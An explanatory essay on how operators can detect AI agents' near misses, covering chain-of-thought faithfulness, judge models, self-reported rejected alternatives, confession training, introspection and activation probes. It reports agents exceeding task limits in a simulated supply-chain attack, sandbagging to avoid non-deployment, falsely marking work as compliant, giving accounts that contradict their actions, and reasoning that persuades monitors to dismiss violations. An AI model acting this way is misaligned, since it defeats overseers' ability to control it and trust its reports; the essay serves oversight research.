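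One way to look for false reasons is to damage part of the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested three small models this way on bracket-matching, logic and arithmetic problems. They took reasoning that led to a correct answer, introduced an error into one step and cut off everything after it. Then they measured how confident the model still was in the correct answer.

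Their measure of confidence uses logits, the raw scores that a network gives to possible next tokens. It takes the highest logit of any correct answer token, subtracts the highest logit of any other token, and divides the result by the typical spread of that model's logits. With LD for this margin, the effect of damaging a step is

NLDD = (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean| × 100

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75, so the model relied heavily on the reasoning. If it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50, and the model was more confident without the correct step.

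Llama-3.1-8B had an average faithfulness score of 84.3 on the logic problems. Gemma-2-9B averaged −52.5 on the same problems while getting 99 per cent of them right, so its written reasoning does not seem to have produced its answers. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored only 20.6 on logic but more than 96 on arithmetic, so a good score on one kind of problem does little to predict the score on another.

The researchers also found that a step's influence peaked 70 to 85 per cent of the way through the reasoning, and that later steps had little or even a negative effect. This could matter for near misses, since an agent may state its objections just before it acts, when it has already settled on a call. But the evidence for that is weak. In the arithmetic problems the peak came at step five of six, so only one step followed it. The models were also much smaller than those behind current agents, and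 none of the tasks involved choosing between tools.

The test from *Position*, which changes the stated reason itself, would be more direct for an agent. It would need more than one run, because the agent might act differently by chance.

### Mentions mistaken for intentions

A simple program could search the reasoning for "delete" and "snapshot" in the same sentence. It would flag the passage above, but also sentences such as these:

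- "The instructions say never to delete a snapshot without approval."
- "Last week someone deleted a snapshot by accident."
- "If the owner asked me to delete the snapshot, I would first check for another copy."

None of them shows that the agent was considering the deletion. Agents that repeat their safety rules before acting would produce many flags of this kind.

The opposite mistake is to treat any mention of a rule as a rejection. AISI tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks with limits on which systems it could target. Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and went past them anyway. It did so substantially less often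 when researchers told it that anything not listed was out of scope.

If the disk-space agent writes "the snapshot is outside what the user asked me to clean up", that sentence is not yet a rejection. It becomes one if the agent then decides against the deletion and doesn't make the deletion call later in the run. An extraction program should record the decision and the absence of the call in separate fields, because they come from the written reasoning and the execution log respectively.

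### When the judge misreads the text

Thousands of runs produce too much reasoning to read by hand, so operators usually use a judge model, a language model that reads each run and labels it. AISI does this at scale to find cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It gives the judge the full sequence of reasoning and actions, and defines cheating as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules explicitly prohibit. Near misses are harder to judge because there is no rule-breaking action to identify.

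Some of the judge's mistakes come from ordinary language. In "deleting it would fix the problem", the judge might link "it" to the disk or a log file. It might overlook the "if" in a conditional sentence, or treat a rejection as final even though the agent returns to the idea two pages later. The judge might also supply an option that the agent never wrote, such as deleting the largest item, because that is an obvious way to free space.

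Requiring an exact quotation for every row helps with the last problem, since ordinary software can check whether the quoted words appear in the reasoning. Checking whether the judge understood those words requires people to label a sample of passages without seeing the judge's answers. The sample needs to include passages in which the judge found nothing, because flagged passages alone would reveal false alarms but no missed cases.

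Better judges won't necessarily remove these errors, because a capable judge may understand the passage and still accept a bad argument in it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### When reading the reasoning helps a monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November. A week later, Exame reported that AISI had used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation when it received only the action log, and 51 per cent when it also received the full reasoning.

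According to Exame, OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records in the comparison nor the reason the monitor did worse. If there were 100 violations in each condition, the 95 per cent margin of error on the 32-point difference would be about 12 points either way. With 25 in each, it would be about 25 points, and the true effect could be quite small. These estimates assume the two conditions were independent samples, which they may not have been. The two percentages also don't measure false alarms. The reasoning might have made the monitor more reluctant to flag anything, in which case it would also have raised fewer false alarms.

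A plausible explanation is that the reasoning contained convincing excuses for the violations. AISI also points to the risk of correlated failures, where models from the same family share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A monitor from another company might have been harder to persuade, but the comparison can't show that.

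Other experiments have found that the reasoning helps monitors detect sabotage. Arnav, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Red-Handed*, told a strong model to carry out a harmful side task while it solved a coding problem, and had a weaker model watch for sabotage. When the sabotage was subtle, the monitor caught about 40 per cent of cases from the reasoning and fewer than 20 per cent from the actions alone. When the sabotage was obvious, misleading explanations in the reasoning sometimes made the monitor worse. A hybrid monitor, which scored the reasoning and the actions separately and then combined the scores, did better than monitoring either one alone.

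This pattern could reconcile the two sets of results. Reasoning helps a monitor most when the actions look innocent, and it can make detection worse when the actions already reveal the violation. In the AISI comparison, the monitor caught 81 per cent of violations from the actions alone, so reading the reasoning could add few new detections and could persuade the monitor to dismiss violations it would otherwise have caught. Still, the experiments used different models and tasks, and the models in *CoT Red-Handed* were instructed to sabotage, so they may have described their plans more openly than an agent acting on its own would.

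A monitor's performance also seems to depend on how much of the reasoning it sees. In another set of sabotage tests, filtering the information improved performance in seven of eight pairings of monitor and test environment. Extracting the relevant passages and evaluating them separately usually worked best. Monitoring the actions alone was never the best option and was the worst in five of the eight pairings. Exame also mentions tests presented at the ICML conference in which the reasoning exposed problems that a monitor missed when it saw only actions.

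Near misses are an extreme case of innocent-looking actions, because the rejected call never appears in the execution log. Identifying them therefore requires the reasoning, even if leaving it out would have helped in the AISI comparison.

A safer design separates extraction from judgement. One model reads the passage and fills in the table, with an exact quotation for each action. A second model, preferably from a different family, rates how harmful the deletion would have been. It receives only the proposed deletion and facts from outside the reasoning, such as the missing approval and the lack of another copy, and not the agent's arguments for or against deleting. Those arguments can still lead the first model to leave out a row, so people would need to check some of the passages from which it extracted nothing.

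## Asking the agent to list what it rejected

An agent's written reasoning includes a rejected option only if the model happens to write about it. For a more consistent record, a developer can ask the agent to give a reason for each call or to list the calls it decided against. These self-reports are easy to store and search, but an agent can produce them whether or not it considered any alternatives.

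### Where developers put the question

The simplest design adds a required reason field to the tool call. In the disk-space example, the agent might call the listing tool and write "find the largest files before removing anything". The reason explains the call the agent made, but it includes a rejected deletion only if the agent mentions it.

Another design is for the operator to instruct the agent that, before making a tool call, it should write down what it is about to do, which alternatives it considered and why it rejected each one. The operator can instead ask for this account after the call or after the whole task.

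*The Epistemic Agent* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a coding agent that runs commands on a computer through a shell tool. With each command, the agent must give a reason and choose one of seven fixed types, such as collecting information, changing state or reverting an earlier change. If the type is missing or the reason is shorter than 20 characters, the command doesn't run and the agent has to correct the call.

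The software saves the time, type, command, reason and outcome of every accepted call in a journal, and marks whether the call was meant to change anything. The journal has no field for rejected options. The closest it has is a list of "dead ends", which are changes the agent made and then undid. The software can refuse a call whose type contradicts its command, such as a deletion labelled as collecting information. Only accepted calls enter the journal, so an operator would have to save these stopped calls somewhere else.

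The reasons an agent gives can still be useful. In one run, an agent built on a weaker model wrote that a summary should count four customers, when the instructions implied seven. A supervisor who read that reason could have caught the mistake before the final check did. But Monperrus points out that a stated reason only claims an intention and isn't evidence of it.

Allam's *GhostTrace* presents a Python library meant to record rejected alternatives, which it calls phantom branches. The library saves them to a file with the time each took and an estimated cost. In the sample code, the developer passes in a description of a decision and a function that accepts or rejects it. The function rejects any description containing the word "risky" and gives the reason "Too risky for production". The sample decision, "Update database schema directly", doesn't contain that word, so the function would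 accept it. The developer's own code supplies the option, the verdict and the reason. A developer could pass in options written by a model instead, but the sample doesn't check whether the model had considered them.

Allam's announcement shows a recording of four decisions with five phantom branches, including a file write rejected as "premature". The library's documentation calls the command that produced the recording a mock recording session, so the demo probably illustrates the file format rather than a real agent's choices.

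The third example is *Deliberate*, an early-access product that garysmith1234 (2026) promises will show what an agent was choosing between. The developer cites an incident in which the victim could see the call that deleted his production volume but not the agent's other options. The developer's description doesn't explain where the product gets those options or what it stores about each.

None of the three developers reports checking the recorded options or reasons against independent evidence. A claim that a tool captures rejected actions describes the tool's purpose, and a working demo shows that the software can save an entry labelled "rejected", but neither shows that the recorded options and reasons are accurate.

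### How a request can create alternatives

Suppose the disk-space agent went straight to listing large files without weighing anything else. If the operator then asks for three rejected alternatives, it could write this:

- Delete the old snapshot. Rejected because it may be the only copy of some records.
- Compress the logs. Rejected because this would free too little space.
- Buy more storage. Rejected because of the cost.

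All the entries are plausible, and a model can write them from general knowledge of full disks. An auditor would probably conclude that the agent had chosen carefully, and might log the first entry as a near miss.

An agent is more likely to invent rejected alternatives if the form has a fixed number of slots. If the form requires three and the agent weighed only one, it has to make up two unless the software accepts incomplete forms. If it weighed five, it has to leave out two, and one of those could be the deletion. Letting the agent list any number of alternatives, including none, would help, although asking about rejected alternatives still implies that there were some.

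Close reading won't reliably expose invented entries. *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason* (tianpan.co, 2026), an engineer's essay without experimental data, warns that a fabricated rationale is often better written than a real one.

### Asking before the call and asking after it

tianpan.co recommends making the agent commit to a reason before it acts. This prevents hindsight, since the agent can't adjust its story to fit a result it hasn't seen. The cost is that the list becomes part of the text from which the model generates the call.

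Without a request to list rejected actions, an agent chooses an action a given the history h, according to P(a | h). After receiving a request r and writing a list l, it chooses according to P(a | h, r, l). The request and list can make an action more or less likely. Writing "delete the snapshot: may be the only copy" could make the deletion less likely because the objection is now in the model's context. It could also make the deletion more likely by introducing an option the agent would not otherwise have considered.

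Monperrus regards this influence as a benefit, because an agent that has to name the type of action must first decide what it is doing. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the post doesn't measure it. A change in behaviour matters if the operator collects lists during testing and later removes the requirement, because the agent in use may then behave differently from the one tested. It matters little if the operator always requires the list.

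The phrase "before the call" can also be misleading. In the printed examples from *The Epistemic Agent*, the reason comes after the command. If the model generates them in that order, it writes the reason before the command runs but after choosing the command. To get the reason before the choice, a developer needs to put it before both the tool's name and its arguments, for example in a separate message.

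Asking the agent for rejected alternatives after a call has run can't alter that call. But the agent has the outcome in its context, and it can pick alternatives that make its choice look sensible. If the answer stays in the context, it can also affect the rest of the run. The operator can avoid this by copying the run, asking the question in the copy and letting the original continue.

Some accounts that agents give afterward are false. Help Net Security reports a case, disclosed by OpenAI in October 2026, in which an agent's answer to its user contradicted its recorded actions.

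### What people get wrong about their own choices

People can give confident but mistaken reasons for what they do. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers judged four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

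*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked at pairs of photographed faces and chose the more attractive one. In some trials, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photo they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected only about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. This effect is known as choice blindness.

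These studies show that a fluent, sincere explanation can be wrong even when the decision was simple and had just been made. They don't show that language models have the same weakness.

### Can models notice their own internal states?

A similar test for a language model requires knowing something about its internal state independently of what it reports. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this by changing the state directly. For each of 50 words, Lindsey took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about that word and its activations on prompts about other words. This gave a pattern that represents the word. Lindsey then added the pattern to the activations of several Claude models from Anthropic, told them that a "thought" might have been injected, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about.

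At the best injection strength and position, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the word in about 20 per cent of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Lindsey concludes that current models have some ability to report on their internal states but still usually fail. Naming the word correctly also doesn't show that the rest of the answer is accurate. For instance, when a model added that the thought felt "overly intense", the experiment provided no way to check whether this reflected anything in its activations.

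Another experiment resembles choice blindness. The researcher asked the model what word a sentence brought to mind, but forced it to give an unrelated answer, such as "bread". When the researcher asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called the answer an accident. If the researcher had injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the model before the forced answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up an explanation for it. Injecting the pattern after the forced answer didn't have this effect.

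This suggests that the model's answer about its intention drew on its earlier activations, which is encouraging for self-reports. But the model also invented an explanation, so an agent might correctly recall whether it intended an action and still give a made-up reason for it. An auditor would have to verify the intention and the reason separately.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test on two large open models, using 821 words. Averaged over injection strengths, Qwen3-235B detected an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of trials, depending on its location in the network, but named the right word in at most 13.9 per cent. In 74.8 per cent of the 4,733 trials where it named a specific wrong word, that word was "apple". "Apple" was also the most common wrong word from Llama 3.1 405B, accounting for 21.3 per cent of its errors.

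The wrong guesses weren't related in meaning to the injected words. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without identifying it, and then fill in a common, concrete word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the problem of invented alternatives. The prompt asked what the thought was about, and the model often gave an answer that didn't come from what it had detected. For an agent, the equivalent of "apple" might be "ask the user first" or "make a backup", which would suit almost any list of rejected options. The comparison is limited because an injected word is an artificial disturbance, while the agent may already have written about a rejected deletion in its reasoning.

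Some of the detections are doubtful too. In one setting that produced many of them, Qwen also said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. The researchers still found more detections than this tendency to say yes could explain.

Small changes to the question can make a large difference to the answer. *Latent Introspection* (2026) asked a model whether a concept had been injected, and its probability of answering yes was 0.2 per cent without an injection and 0.3 per cent with one. When the prompt also explained how a model might access its earlier internal states, the probability with an injection rose to 39.9 per cent, while false positives increased by only 0.6 percentage points. An agent that reports no rejected options may therefore have some that it would report if asked differently.

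*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the two abilities to largely separate parts of the network, with naming occurring in later layers than detection. It also finds that training affects what a model reports. When the researchers removed from Gemma3-27B an internal direction associated with refusing requests, the model's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false positive rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A developer who updates a model could therefore change its self-reports without changing how it makes decisions.

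### Answers that would fit any agent

A list of alternatives can also be accurate by luck, because agents in the same situation tend to have similar options. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models' predictions of their own behaviour reflect anything beyond what is true of AI assistants in general. The study measured how often 12 models did certain things, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objected, under varying conditions in nine evaluations. It then asked the models to predict their own rates.

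The researchers scored the predictions by correlation, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

| Basis for the prediction | Mean correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same model's answer about capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
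| The average of what other models say about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking about a generic agent, and it introduced a bias. Where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rates about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. If lists of rejected actions share this bias, an agent will tend to leave out the harmful option, which is the most important entry in a near-miss record.

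Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions, not accounts of past decisions. An account should be easier to get right because the agent may be able to read the text of its own run, but that text doesn't help if the agent never wrote down the option it rejected.

### Training a model to confess

Developers can also train a model to report on itself honestly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that writes a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheats on a task can earn a reward for admitting it without losing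 the reward it got by cheating.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that didn't have those lengths, then reported in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4 per cent probability that the model broke an instruction and didn't confess. Read literally, this is a share of all runs, including those without a violation. If the model broke instructions in half the runs, it would have failed to confess to about 9 per cent of its violations. If it did so in a tenth of them, it would have failed to confess to 44 per cent. OpenAI attributes most of the missed cases to confusion rather than deceit, and calls the work a proof of concept.

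*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with improved training, looked at what the confessions contained. It found that training made little difference when the model had behaved well, but when the model had behaved badly, training made it much more likely to link the behaviour to an instruction it had failed to follow.

The results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, in which the model deliberately gives wrong answers. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it was trying to stay below that score. In a near-miss record, the reason could distinguish an agent that respects the rules from one that expects to be caught.

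Barak and colleagues argue that confession training works because telling the truth is easier than defending a lie. A model that cheated on a test can point to the code it used, and the judge can check that code. I doubt this argument applies to rejected actions. An agent can say it rejected deleting the snapshot just as easily whether or not it ever considered doing so, and the judge has no executed call to check. Training on such reports could even reward made-up entries if the judge gives higher scores to longer, more thoughtful lists.

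A confession also has a fixed structure. Its questions concern the instructions that the answer should have followed, and an agent that decides against the deletion has broken none of them. The agent could mention the deletion as a difficult judgement call, but Barak and colleagues warn that a model that answers questions honestly may still not volunteer other information. In their early comparison, a monitor given confessions often did worse than one given the written reasoning, although confessions helped in some cases. They note that many of those tests measured the influence of hints or biases, which confessions weren't designed to reveal.

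### Comparing with runs where nobody asked

Operators can test whether an agent invents alternatives by running it with and without the request to list them. They would start 100 runs from the same point with no mention of alternatives, and another 100 in which the agent must list them before its first call. In the first group, readers who haven't seen the lists extract the options the agent weighed in its written reasoning. Results for the disk-space agent might look like this (the numbers are made up).

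| Option | Runs that list it when asked | Runs that weigh it when nobody asks |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the snapshot | 38 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Compress the logs | 90 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Buy more storage | 85 of 100 | 2 of 100 |

Asking for a list probably produced most of the entries about storage. Some may still be accurate, because the agent may have weighed buying storage once it had to write a list. It may also have considered storage in the other group without writing about it. The snapshot figures are close, but matching totals can't show that any particular list is right.

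The operator can use the same runs to check whether the request changes the agent's decisions. If the agent deletes the snapshot in 20 of the runs without the request and 5 of the runs with it, asking for the list may be a useful precaution, but the list is a poor guide to how the agent behaves when it isn't asked for one. Two groups of runs will differ somewhat by chance, so the operator should also split the runs without the request in half and see how much the halves differ.

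A list the agent writes after a run can be compared more directly with its reasoning. The operator copies a finished run in which nobody asked for alternatives, asks the agent in the copy which tool calls it rejected, and compares the answer with the reasoning from the original run. This is worth doing twice, once with the reasoning still in the context and once with it removed. If the list matches only when the reasoning is present, the agent may just be copying from it, and the operator could extract the same options from the reasoning without asking.

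As a baseline, another model can receive the same log without the reasoning and guess what the agent rejected. If its guesses match the reasoning as well as the agent's own list does, the list adds nothing specific to that agent. Barak and colleagues leave open whether a model's confessions are more accurate about its own runs than about another model's.

Finally, the operator can vary the number of slots the form provides for rejected alternatives. Some test cases should leave the agent almost nothing to decide, such as a request to read one named file with the only tool available. If the agent lists one alternative when the form has one slot and five when it has five, the number of slots is determining the length of the list.

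## Reading decisions from internal activations

An agent can consider a tool call and drop it without writing about it or mentioning it when asked. If the dropped call leaves any trace, it is in the model's activations. Probes can read some decisions from these activations, in some cases before the agent has generated any text. Researchers disagree about how early this works and whether the probes detect decisions at all.

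### How an activation probe works

Suppose the operator of the disk-space agent wants a probe for deletions.

1. The operator runs the agent on many tasks and saves the activations from one layer of the network at a fixed point, such as the last token before the reasoning. In a small model this is a list of a few thousand numbers per run.
2. The operator labels each run by what the agent went on to do: 1 if it called the deletion tool and 0 if it didn't.
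3. A fitting procedure finds the weights that best separate the two groups.
4. The operator tests the probe on runs that played no part in the fitting.

The usual probe is a logistic classifier, which predicts the probability of the action as

p = σ(w · x), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the list of saved activations and w is the list of weights. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the sum into a probability. A sum of 0 gives 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88.

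Researchers mostly evaluate probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run with a deletion than to a randomly chosen run without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy is less useful for rare actions. If 5 runs in 100 contain a deletion, a probe that always predicts "no deletion" is 95 per cent accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5.

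A probe's predictions depend on how its training data was labelled. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* labelled tasks by whether the model failed them without a tool, and its probes predicted this with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 in six models. The same models often called tools they didn't need. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. A probe trained on these labels can therefore predict that a task needs no tool even when the model is about to call one.

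A probe for decisions needs training labels taken from the agent's actions. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained separate probes for whether a tool was necessary and whether the model called one. The signal for the action was strongest near the end of the prompt and in the later layers.

### Predictions before the reasoning starts

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for early decisions. The paper studies two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks that test a model's decision about whether to call a tool. When2Call includes requests that need a tool, requests with missing information and requests that the available tools can't handle. The second benchmark combines two parts of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), one with simple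 solvable requests and one where the tools don't match the request.

The researchers saved the model's activations just before the first reasoning token, at several points during the reasoning, and at its end. They trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and position to predict whether the model would call a tool. They split the data into five parts and tested the probes on each part after training them on the other four.

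Before the model began reasoning, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four pairings of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC dropped about 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, then recovered to almost 1 by the end. The early probe's prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80 per cent of the time, and the later prediction almost always matched what the model did.

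About 57 per cent of the When2Call examples call for a tool, so always predicting "tool" might already agree more than half the time, which makes agreement of 80 per cent less impressive. The runs where the two predictions differ are the most interesting ones for a near-miss record. If the early probe predicts a call and the model makes none, the model may have started with a tendency to call the tool and lost it while reasoning, or the early probe may have been wrong.

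A larger problem is that Esakkiraja and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier that uses only the prompt. In the BFCL data, most requests that need a tool come from one source, while those that need no tool come from another. A probe could do well by recognising the source, or by detecting that no tool fits the request, without detecting any decision by the model.

### Pushing the decision the other way

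Activation steering can test whether the pattern behind a probe affects behaviour. Esakkiraja and colleagues averaged the activations before the reasoning, separately for runs that ended in a tool call (μ₊) and runs that didn't (μ₋). They then added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations h during new runs:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards calling a tool, and a negative α pushes it away. For each direction, model and benchmark, the test used 100 held-out cases in which the unsteered model had done the opposite. The table gives the share of cases that flipped at the weakest and strongest settings. Those settings were 4 and 12 times the difference, except for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where they were 10 and 30 times.

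| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed, weakest to strongest | Calls induced, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 10% to 49% | 16% to 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 6% to 26% | 11% to 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 10% to 11% | 3% to 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 9% to 58% | 29% to 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task, with activations of similar size. This flipped no decisions in any model or benchmark, so the flips don't seem to come from disturbing the model in general.

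The experiment still doesn't show that the decision was fixed before the reasoning. The researchers calculated the direction from activations before the reasoning, but added it while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its output. Adding it could have changed the reasoning step by step, or affected the tokens that start the call. The changes were also large, with even the weakest setting moving the activations by four times the average difference between the two groups. That setting flipped fewer than 20 per cent of cases in seven of the eight combinations of model, benchmark and direction.

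The steered reasoning usually supported the new action. In one case, a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unsteered Qwen3-4B explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, its reasoning included the same mismatch but concluded that setting the volume to 100 was the correct response.

Two judge models sorted the changes into six categories and agreed on the category for 161 of the flips towards a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak argument. Flips away from a tool call showed more hesitation and changes of direction. For example, given a request for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the model deliberated at length about whether the city name needed a state, then asked for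 more information instead of searching.

These cases add to the evidence that written reasoning can justify a choice after the fact. But the researchers had to push the models to produce them, so the cases don't show how often this happens in ordinary runs.

### A decision that forms at the end

A different task gave almost the opposite result. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The model, Qwen3-8B, can answer with or without written reasoning. The assistant had no tools, but choosing whether to speak resembles choosing whether to make a tool call, which is the decision a near-miss record covers.

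They compared their probes with a text baseline, a classifier that predicts the same decision from the words in the conversation.

| Where the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text baseline, no activations | 0.631 |
| Before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| 25, 50 and 75 per cent through the reasoning | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For the first three quarters of the reasoning, the decision was only slightly easier to predict from the activations than from the conversation. The probe's advantage of 0.033 before the reasoning began is smaller than the variation between repeated tests. The measurements over the course of the reasoning cover 196 examples and only four positions, so they can't show exactly when in the last quarter the decision became readable.

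Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned a version of the model to output its decision without reasoning. A probe on that version reached 0.997 before the model produced any output, compared with 0.621 for its text baseline. The method can therefore find an early decision when there is one, which makes the low score for the reasoning model more convincing.

Much of the difference from *Therefore I am. I Think* could come from stricter controls. Many of the silent examples in the full data came from ordinary background dialogue, while those where the assistant should speak came from constructed scenarios. A probe trained on the mixture could learn to tell these sources apart. When Mendi and Bent compared only examples of the same kind, the early signal fell close to the text baseline. They also chose the best layer using only training data, to avoid picking one that happened to do well on the test.

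Another test suggests that the content of the reasoning affected the model's decisions. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7 per cent of decisions, while replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. The effect of content was modest, and most of the disruption came from breaking the model's usual format.

A five-way probe for the kind of situation, such as a factual error or a missing definition in the conversation, scored 0.506 before the reasoning and 0.335 at the end, where chance is 0.20. A model may recognise the situation early, well before it decides what to do about it. In the disk-space example, an early signal about "old backups" could appear in every run where the snapshot is on the disk, whether or not the agent is inclined to delete it.

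The early result also depended on the conversation format. When Mendi and Bent used complete conversations instead of short reconstructed ones, they did find a modest early signal beyond the text baseline, although the decision was still much easier to read after the reasoning.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The two results may both be right, because some decisions need reasoning and others don't. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions after writing their reasoning, and the probes predicted the answer from activations at the last token before the reasoning began. The averages below come from the paper's results for the individual models.

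| Task | Average AUROC before the reasoning | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

The answer could be predicted almost perfectly in the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped. It was hardest to predict in logical deduction, where the models often needed the intermediate steps. But the relationship is loose, since reasoning helped about as much with the sports sentences as with logic, yet the sports answers were much easier to predict. Gemma 2 9B also gained the most from reasoning on the logic task while having the highest early AUROC there.

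A model's answer can still change after a probe can read it from the activations. When Cox and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with dots, at most 20 per cent of answers changed in 18 of 20 pairings of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, between 52 and 78 per cent of answers changed on the anachronism task, even though early probes had predicted the answers to that task nearly perfectly.

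Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering by the same amount in random directions. The steered models sometimes invented a premise to fit the new answer. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, which made it plausible that he had taken a free throw. Others stated correct premises and then gave a conclusion that contradicted them. As in *Therefore I am. I Think*, the steering was applied throughout the output, including the final answer. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect could come from biasing the answer tokens directly.

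They also tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open model trained to reason before it answers. Its early signal was much weaker except on anachronisms, and steering had barely more effect than random directions did. They suggest that reasoning models may depend more on their written reasoning. But Esakkiraja and colleagues found strong early signals in the same model when the decision was whether to call a tool, so model type can't be the whole explanation. The difficulty of the decision probably matters more.

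The timing of an agent's choice affects which near misses a probe could find. If the choice is settled before the agent reasons, reruns from that point will nearly always end the same way, so there will be few near misses in the sense of likely alternatives. If the choice forms during the reasoning, reruns may split between actions, but an early probe will detect little about it. For example, if the disk-space agent's choice depends on a note it has not opened yet, no probe applied before it reads the note could predict that choice.

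### The next word or the final choice

Reading the activations later in the reasoning has a different problem, which is that a probe might detect an upcoming word rather than a decision to act. Before a model writes a word, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If the agent is about to write "I shouldn't delete the snapshot", a probe might give a high score for deletion just before "delete", even though the agent is rejecting the action.

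In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They took correct solutions in which the model mentioned a wrong candidate before the right one, and read the activations at the token just before that first wrong candidate. They trained two probes of the same type on these activations, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other the final answer.

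| Model | Candidate about to appear (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

To compare the probes, the researchers subtracted chance from each of these accuracies and took the difference. The gap was 69.6 percentage points for Qwen and 57.5 for Llama. At these positions, the next candidate was far easier to read from the activations than the model's eventual answer.

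The probe's accuracy in predicting the final answer rose sharply just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy was 18.2 per cent sixteen tokens before the answer, 39.3 per cent four tokens before and 85.7 per cent one token before, then fell to 38.9 per cent two tokens after. A researcher who looked only at the token before the answer could conclude that the model had reached a decision, when the probe may have been detecting the word the model was about to write.

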